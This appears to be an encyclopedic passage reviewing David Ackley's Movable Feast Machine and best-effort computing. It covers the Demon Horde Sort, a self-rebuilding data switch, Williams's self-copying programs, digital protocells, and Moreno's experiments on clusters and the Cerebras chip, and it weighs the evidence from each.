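Most of this design is older than *Bespoke Physics for Living Technology*. The 2011 workshop paper already included event windows, atoms, simple membranes and sorting by programs that copy themselves. In a lecture the following month, Ackley added the DReg rules and described the approach as "Software engineering meets artificial chemistry". Ackley and Williams then showed how a self-regulating population could carry out a sorting task and, in a longer paper with Cannon, sketched how the machine could evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions.

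What the 2013 article added was mainly the general argument for a bespoke physics, along with data on its competing digital organisms.

Ackley and Small (2014), in *Indefinitely Scalable Computing = Artificial Life Engineering*, presented the idea of a common virtual physics to artificial life researchers and suggested that indefinite scalability might be one of the properties it must have. Ackley's reason for the title's equation is that life is already "a self-repairing, space-filling, programmable computing system", so the designers of very large computers will need its principles.

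The design of the Movable Feast Machine suggests a compromise between a shared physics, which people can't tailor to their own purposes, and a bespoke one. Researchers could agree on the grid, the event window and the way events work, and still write their own elements. Sharing a grid would not make those elements compatible. For example, a membrane from one laboratory would still fail if an element from another overwrote it.

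In *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015), David and Elena Ackley proposed "active media", a more general description of what such hardware should offer to software. It resembles a probabilistic cellular automaton, but they designed it to be scalable and practical to program, whereas theorists usually want automata that are simple and easy to analyse. This choice makes the behaviour of elements harder to calculate. The DReg calculation is possible because DReg has only four rules, and few useful elements are that simple. Programmers will often have to run a simulation to find out what their elements do, and the paper describes its data from sample programs as anecdotal.

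The same paper introduced ulam, a language designed to resemble the object-oriented languages that many programmers already use. A compiler translates an element from ulam into C++ and then into machine code that the simulator can load while running. In 2016 Ackley hoped to load such code into physical tiles soon. The *ULAM* compiler and the simulator in the *MFM codebase* are free software, and by March 2016 people could install both as ready-made packages, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Great Innovative Idea- Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (2016).

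Ackley and Cannon expected complaints that the machine would be too painful to program, perhaps because its atoms or event windows were too small. They answered, "You might well be right. Let's find out." Ulam made individual elements easier to write, but programmers still had to work out how to build objects too large to fit in any single event window. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) addressed part of this problem with SPLAT, a small language that extends ulam. A SPLAT programmer describes a pattern of neighbouring atoms and the pattern that should replace it. Ackley used SPLAT to build a digital protocell much larger than an event window, and reports that it took very little code to let such cells split and fuse.

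## Experiments, objections and later tests

Competition between the digital organisms in Ackley's 2013 article creates a risk that ordinary programs don't face. Organisms that only copy themselves may outbreed those that also do useful work, so the population could thrive while its useful output stops.

The self-copying sorting programs of 2011 had already combined reproduction with useful work. That work produced the Demon Horde Sort, which Ackley later called one of the earliest machines the project investigated. The organisms in the article were probably a version of it, since it has a self-maintaining population and a stream of outside data.

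### The Demon Horde Sort

The sort takes place in a channel on a simulated grid. Emitters at the right end release Data atoms, each holding a random 32-bit number, and absorbers at the left end remove them. Atoms called Sorters carry the numbers across. Small numbers should leave near the top of the channel and large ones near the bottom.

Each Sorter repeats the same steps:

1. It finds a Data atom that it could move from right to left.
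2. It compares the atom's number with the last number it moved, which it has stored in its own bits.
3. If the new number is larger, it tries to move the atom down as well as left. If the new number is smaller, it tries to move the atom up.
4. It stores the new number for the next comparison.

Suppose a Sorter last moved 500 and then finds 800. It moves 800 down and stores that number. If it next finds 600, it moves 600 up, although it would have moved 600 down before finding 800. Single moves are therefore often wrong. The stored number lets a Sorter compare two Data atoms that were never in the same event window. The slow DReg process keeps the density of Sorters reasonable.

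A rough calculation shows why many unreliable moves can still sort. Assume that every carry shifts a number by one row, and that the Sorter's stored number is a random one from the stream. A number larger than a fraction *q* of the stream moves down with probability *q* and up with probability 1 − *q*. Its average downward shift per carry is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 rows.

A number at the 90th percentile drifts down by 0.8 rows per carry, while the median doesn't drift. If two numbers at the 40th and 60th percentiles start on the same row, there is about a 10% chance that the larger one is level with or above the smaller one after 25 carries each. After 100 carries each, the chance is under 0.5%.

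This estimate does not account for the channel's walls, or for the fact that a Sorter near the bottom will mostly meet large numbers, which makes its comparisons finer. But it fits Ackley's report that sorting generally improves as the channel gets longer relative to its width. The channel's width limits how finely it can sort. With 40 rows, each row would at best collect a fortieth of the possible numbers, or about 107 million values, in no particular order.

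### Uses that need exact answers

Many computer users need exact answers, and a nearly sorted list of bank transactions may be useless to them. People raised this objection as soon as Ackley presented the machine at the 2011 workshop. Akoush and colleagues record that Toby Murray asked whether anyone could quantify the error in its output. Ackley acknowledged that this was a hard problem and said that replication and repetition could reduce the error. Michael Walfish asked what kinds of computation the machine could represent, and Ackley answered that it could represent any computation in the category of "stochastic flow-sorting", which excludes much of what computers do.

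By 2016 Ackley had a bolder reply to the question of how the Demon Horde Sort can possibly sort correctly. In an imaginary interview, he answers, "It doesn't." He says correctness "really isn't an option" because the emitters release numbers intermittently and unpredictably, so nobody can say what the correct maximum is at any given moment.

That describes an endless stream fairly, but it depends on the choice of problem. A fixed list of 1,000 numbers has one correct order (apart from ties), and a machine either produces it or doesn't. The same is true of a payroll or a cryptographic signature, where one wrong bit makes the result worthless. Ackley's reply explains why the sort is a sensible test for best-effort computing, but it doesn't show how such a machine would handle these other jobs.

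Unreliable parts can still produce reliable results. Gács (2000), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, considers automata in which every possible local change, including every error, has some chance of happening. Even storing a single bit forever is difficult under these conditions, but some two-dimensional automata can do it. Theorists can use this solution to build a fairly simple three-dimensional automaton that tolerates faults and can carry out any computation. The simple method requires all the cells to update together, which Ackley's machine can't do. For harder cases, including automata without synchronised updates, Gács uses a more complex technique that organises the cells into blocks.

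Proofs of this kind depend on an assumption about the errors, such as a limit on how often they occur, which Ackley's best-effort hardware doesn't guarantee. An engineer willing to make that assumption could still aim for exact answers on a machine without a central processor, but the machine would need extra cells and extra time.

Ackley's better argument is that an algorithm's exactness on perfect hardware can hide its fragility. The 2013 essay *Beyond Efficiency*, which Ackley summarises on a home page, uses sorting to illustrate this. An efficient method may split a list into "large" and "small" halves and never compare across the split again, so one faulty comparison can leave a number far from its proper place. A slower method that keeps comparing neighbours has more chances to correct the mistake. This is a reason to prefer the slower method when comparisons are unreliable, but using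 it on reliable hardware wastes time.

Ackley extended the complaint to AI research, where "neats" favour clean formal methods and "scruffies" favour whatever works. He wrote in 2016 that deterministic computers had given the neats a home-court advantage, and that it was time for them to "try playing an away game".

### A data switch that rebuilds itself

The Demon Horde Sort tolerates errors mainly because no single Sorter matters. A structure with a definite shape is harder to maintain. Ackley tested one such structure, a toy data switch that receives data at four ports and sends each item to its intended port.

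The switch grows from one atom, which starts a box. The box surrounds itself with passive walls containing the four ports. Inside, evenly spaced atoms form a routing grid. They detect nearby ports and pass this information to each other, creating gradients that guide the data towards the right exit. Each data cell carries 32 bits of content and an 8-bit sequence number, although the switch doesn't put the cells back in order.

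Ackley ran the switch across four simulated tiles:

| Time (AEPS) | State of the switch |
|---:|---|
| 0 | A single atom |
| 1,000 | Fully assembled, with a backlog of data |
| 2,000 | Running smoothly |
| 2,500 | Ackley resets three of the four tiles |
| 3,000 | Almost healed |

The switch needs no separate repair program, because the rules that built it also rebuild it. Ackley contrasts this with traditional computing, in which programmers build something once and trust it to stay intact.

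The demonstration is a limited test of robustness. Resetting a tile erases its contents cleanly, and the surviving tile still held working parts of the switch. A tile that kept running but produced bad atoms might do more harm than an empty one. Healing restored the switch's structure but not the data, so senders would have to resend whatever was on the three tiles. Ackley reports only one brief example, without repeated trials or a count of lost data.

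### Williams's self-copying programs

The switch can regrow because a programmer wrote its plan into the elements. In a 2014 response to Ackley's article, Williams built programs that copy themselves by running their own code. Williams adopted the idea of a bespoke physics and argued that computations written for such a physics are "literally machines".

Williams starts with a program in a small Lisp-like language and compiles it into basic instructions and the values they use. Each becomes a separate object drifting on the grid, with no central processor. An instruction receives a message containing the current state of the computation, changes that state, and passes the message on when it meets the next instruction.

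The simplest program has 37 parts. It reads them one by one and makes a copy of each. When it finishes, both the original and the copy start running. Williams simulated it on a grid of 256 by 256 sites and averaged ten runs. The average number of copies of each part, which Williams calls redundancy, closely followed the formula

redundancy = (t / 97)⁵ + 1,

where *t* is the time in millions of updates. Redundancy therefore reached 2 after 97 million updates and 33 after 194 million.

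Growth was this fast because redundancy and speed reinforce each other. A message waits until its carrier drifts close to the right recipient. With more copies of every part, a suitable recipient is usually nearer, so the program runs faster and makes the next copies sooner. Williams also describes the program as becoming more robust, but that conclusion comes from earlier work on redundancy, since the ten runs measured growth and not recovery from damage.

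Drifting is still a slow way to deliver messages. Williams's improved version links the parts into a loop, sorted by address, and messages travel around it. On a grid of the same size, the 37-part program doubled after about 450,000 updates, roughly 200 times sooner than with drifting.

In tests of the improved version on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the time a loop took to assemble was inversely proportional to the population, but the time the program took to run stayed at about 27,000 updates per site. According to Williams's fitted curves, the two times are equal at a population of about 43. Above that, running the program takes most of the time, so extra copies help much less.

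The larger programs are quines, which carry a description of themselves. A quine uses its description twice, once to build a new program and once to copy the description into it. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

| Parts | How the program reproduces | Updates per site for one run |
|---:|---|---:|
| 37 | Reads and copies its own parts | 27,000 |
| 107 | Copies its description once and uses the copy twice | 270,000 |
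| 327 | Copies its description twice | 2.2 million |
| 990 | Copies its source code and compiles it | 25 million |

These programs are much greater achievements than the one-line Fork Bomb, especially the 990-part program, which contains its own compiler. However, the 990-part program has about 27 times as many parts as the smallest one and takes over 900 times as long to run. Williams attributes the long running time to building the program's working memory, because the time this takes grows with the square of the memory's size. Williams says the replicators must become efficient before they can be useful.

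Williams lists two other unsolved problems. The loops don't isolate one organism's description from another's, and the programs don't introduce variation when they reproduce. The 990-part program copied itself perfectly across generations, which is good for reliability but leaves no differences for natural selection to select among. Tierra and Avida avoid this problem because the host system makes random changes to the organisms.

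### Programming large structures

Ackley designed his 2018 digital protocells partly to provide isolation. They are also relevant to the complaint that the Movable Feast Machine is too hard to program. No single event can access a whole protocell, so one side may start moving left while the other moves right.

Ackley's first protocell, C211, has a loose interior of variable density, the "cytoplasm", surrounded by a two-layer membrane. Cytoplasm atoms coordinate by gossip, each passing information to its neighbours, so that eventually the whole cell can act together. The membrane atoms store no information about the cell's planned actions. They respond only to their surroundings, so the membrane adapts as the cytoplasm moves. It also partly shields the interior from the outside.

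Each cytoplasm atom has dozens of unused bits, which programmers or evolution could use to add functions without redesigning the cell. Ackley later developed another membrane, C212, and worked with Elena Ackley on techniques for tracking the life histories of protocells. The long-term goal is digital multicellular organisms.

In 2023 Ackley presented *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine*, which combines reproduction and programmability in one object. In *Trust, but Verify* (2026), Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues cite it as an example of work aimed at custom experimental hardware.

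This sequence is good evidence against the claim that large structures are impossible to program. It is weaker evidence about how hard they are for other people to program, because Ackley designed the machine and SPLAT as well as the protocells. The SPLAT programs are encouragingly short, but short code can take a long time to get right when its effects emerge from thousands of random events. A fairer test would give the same task to programmers outside the project and record how long they took.

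### Best-effort computing on real hardware

The sort, the switch and Williams's replicators all ran in simulation on ordinary computers, so they can't show whether best-effort methods save time or money. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who use conventional hardware.

Matthew Moreno argued for this approach in the 2020 essay *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability*, using as a precedent AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet's designers adapted their methods to graphics chips already on the market, and its success later encouraged companies to build specialized chips. Moreno suggests that artificial life could develop in the same way, beginning with scientific computing clusters.

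Clusters lack the fault tolerance and unlimited growth that indefinite scalability requires, but they have fast links between distant processors, which Ackley's principle forbids. The essay calculates that these links reduce the best-case number of steps a message needs on a one-dimensional chain of processors, but don't guarantee a better growth rate on two- and three-dimensional grids. They do help in one standard type of network. These results partly support Ackley, since a grid without long links may lose less than one would expect. The essay's evolutionary runs used only two threads, so they didn't test performance on a large machine.

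*Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware* (2022) focuses on communication and leaves out most other kinds of best-effort computing. It accepts that massively distributed systems will need best-effort methods, but adds that these methods suit some applications better than others. Some real-time control systems have no alternative because they can't pause or retry.

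Moreno and colleagues tested best-effort communication on a university cluster. One workload was DISHTINY, a simulation of evolving multicellular organisms, with 3,600 cells per process. The other was a graph-colouring puzzle with 2,048 points per process, where the goal is to give each point a different colour from its neighbours. In the synchronised version, the processes waited for each other. In the best-effort version, they carried on with whatever information had arrived, and the software could drop a message when its outgoing queue was full.

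The team ran both workloads on 1, 4, 16 and 64 processes, with one process on each computer and ten repetitions. The work per process stayed constant, so a perfectly scalable program would run at the same speed at every process count.

| Change from 1 to 64 processes | Synchronised | Best-effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| DISHTINY: efficiency retained | 47% | 92% |
| Colouring: speed lost | 95% | 36% |
| Colouring: growth in errors | 4.5× | 1.3× |

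At 64 processes, the best-effort version of DISHTINY was 2.1 times as fast as the synchronised one. The best-effort colouring program was 12.5 times as fast as its synchronised version and had 73% fewer errors in its solution. It improved in both ways because its processes spent more of their time working on the puzzle.

In further colouring tests, the team compared 64 processes with 256. The typical delay and rate of message loss didn't get detectably worse, although the worst cases did. The most extreme problems all involved one faulty computer. Including it made some of the worst readings orders of magnitude worse but barely affected the typical process. Ackley hopes that failures in a much larger machine will stay local in this way.

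These hardware experiments tested only part of Ackley's proposal. The processors still carried out their instructions deterministically, and the communication system guaranteed delivery of every message it had accepted. The gains came from not waiting and from dropping some messages. The results don't show that a computer would become faster or cheaper if its processors could make mistakes.

The study also reports simulations on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with about 880,000 small processors. Like Ackley's tiles, each processor has its own memory and communicates directly only with its neighbours. One simulation followed 226 million digital organisms for 5 million generations in about ten minutes. The researchers regularly sampled organisms and reconstructed their ancestry from markers in their genomes, rather than recording every birth.

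In February 2026, part of one row of processors on a chip began exporting bad data. About 5% of the 32-bit words from that region contained errors, which corrupted 0.03% of the genomes collected overall. The researchers could exclude the bad region and keep using the chip for two months. Checks showed that the simulation itself was unaffected, so the incident demonstrates the success of best-effort record-keeping, not of computing with faulty processors.

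Too many family lines also seemed to travel from the bottom of the chip to the top, and the researchers traced this to a small imbalance in migration between processors. Unlike random errors, which may cancel out over a long run, a small bias can accumulate, and a user who expects approximate results might not notice it.

Moreno and colleagues expect the benefits to depend on the problem. Methods that already use randomness or search for a good enough solution, including the usual way of training neural networks, are good candidates. Other fields need reliable digital machines, sometimes because regulations require them. With best-effort computing, repeating a run also may not produce exactly the same result.

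The remaining objection is cost. Ackley says the tiles need only conventional electronics manufacturing, with no breakthrough in materials, but a machine made of them would still have to compete with mass-produced hardware. Moreno and colleagues point out that the most advanced hardware overwhelmingly serves AI, and they would rather adapt to it than wait for special machines. Their speedups weaken the economic case for Ackley's tiles, because users can get some of the benefits of best-effort computing without buying a new kind of computer.
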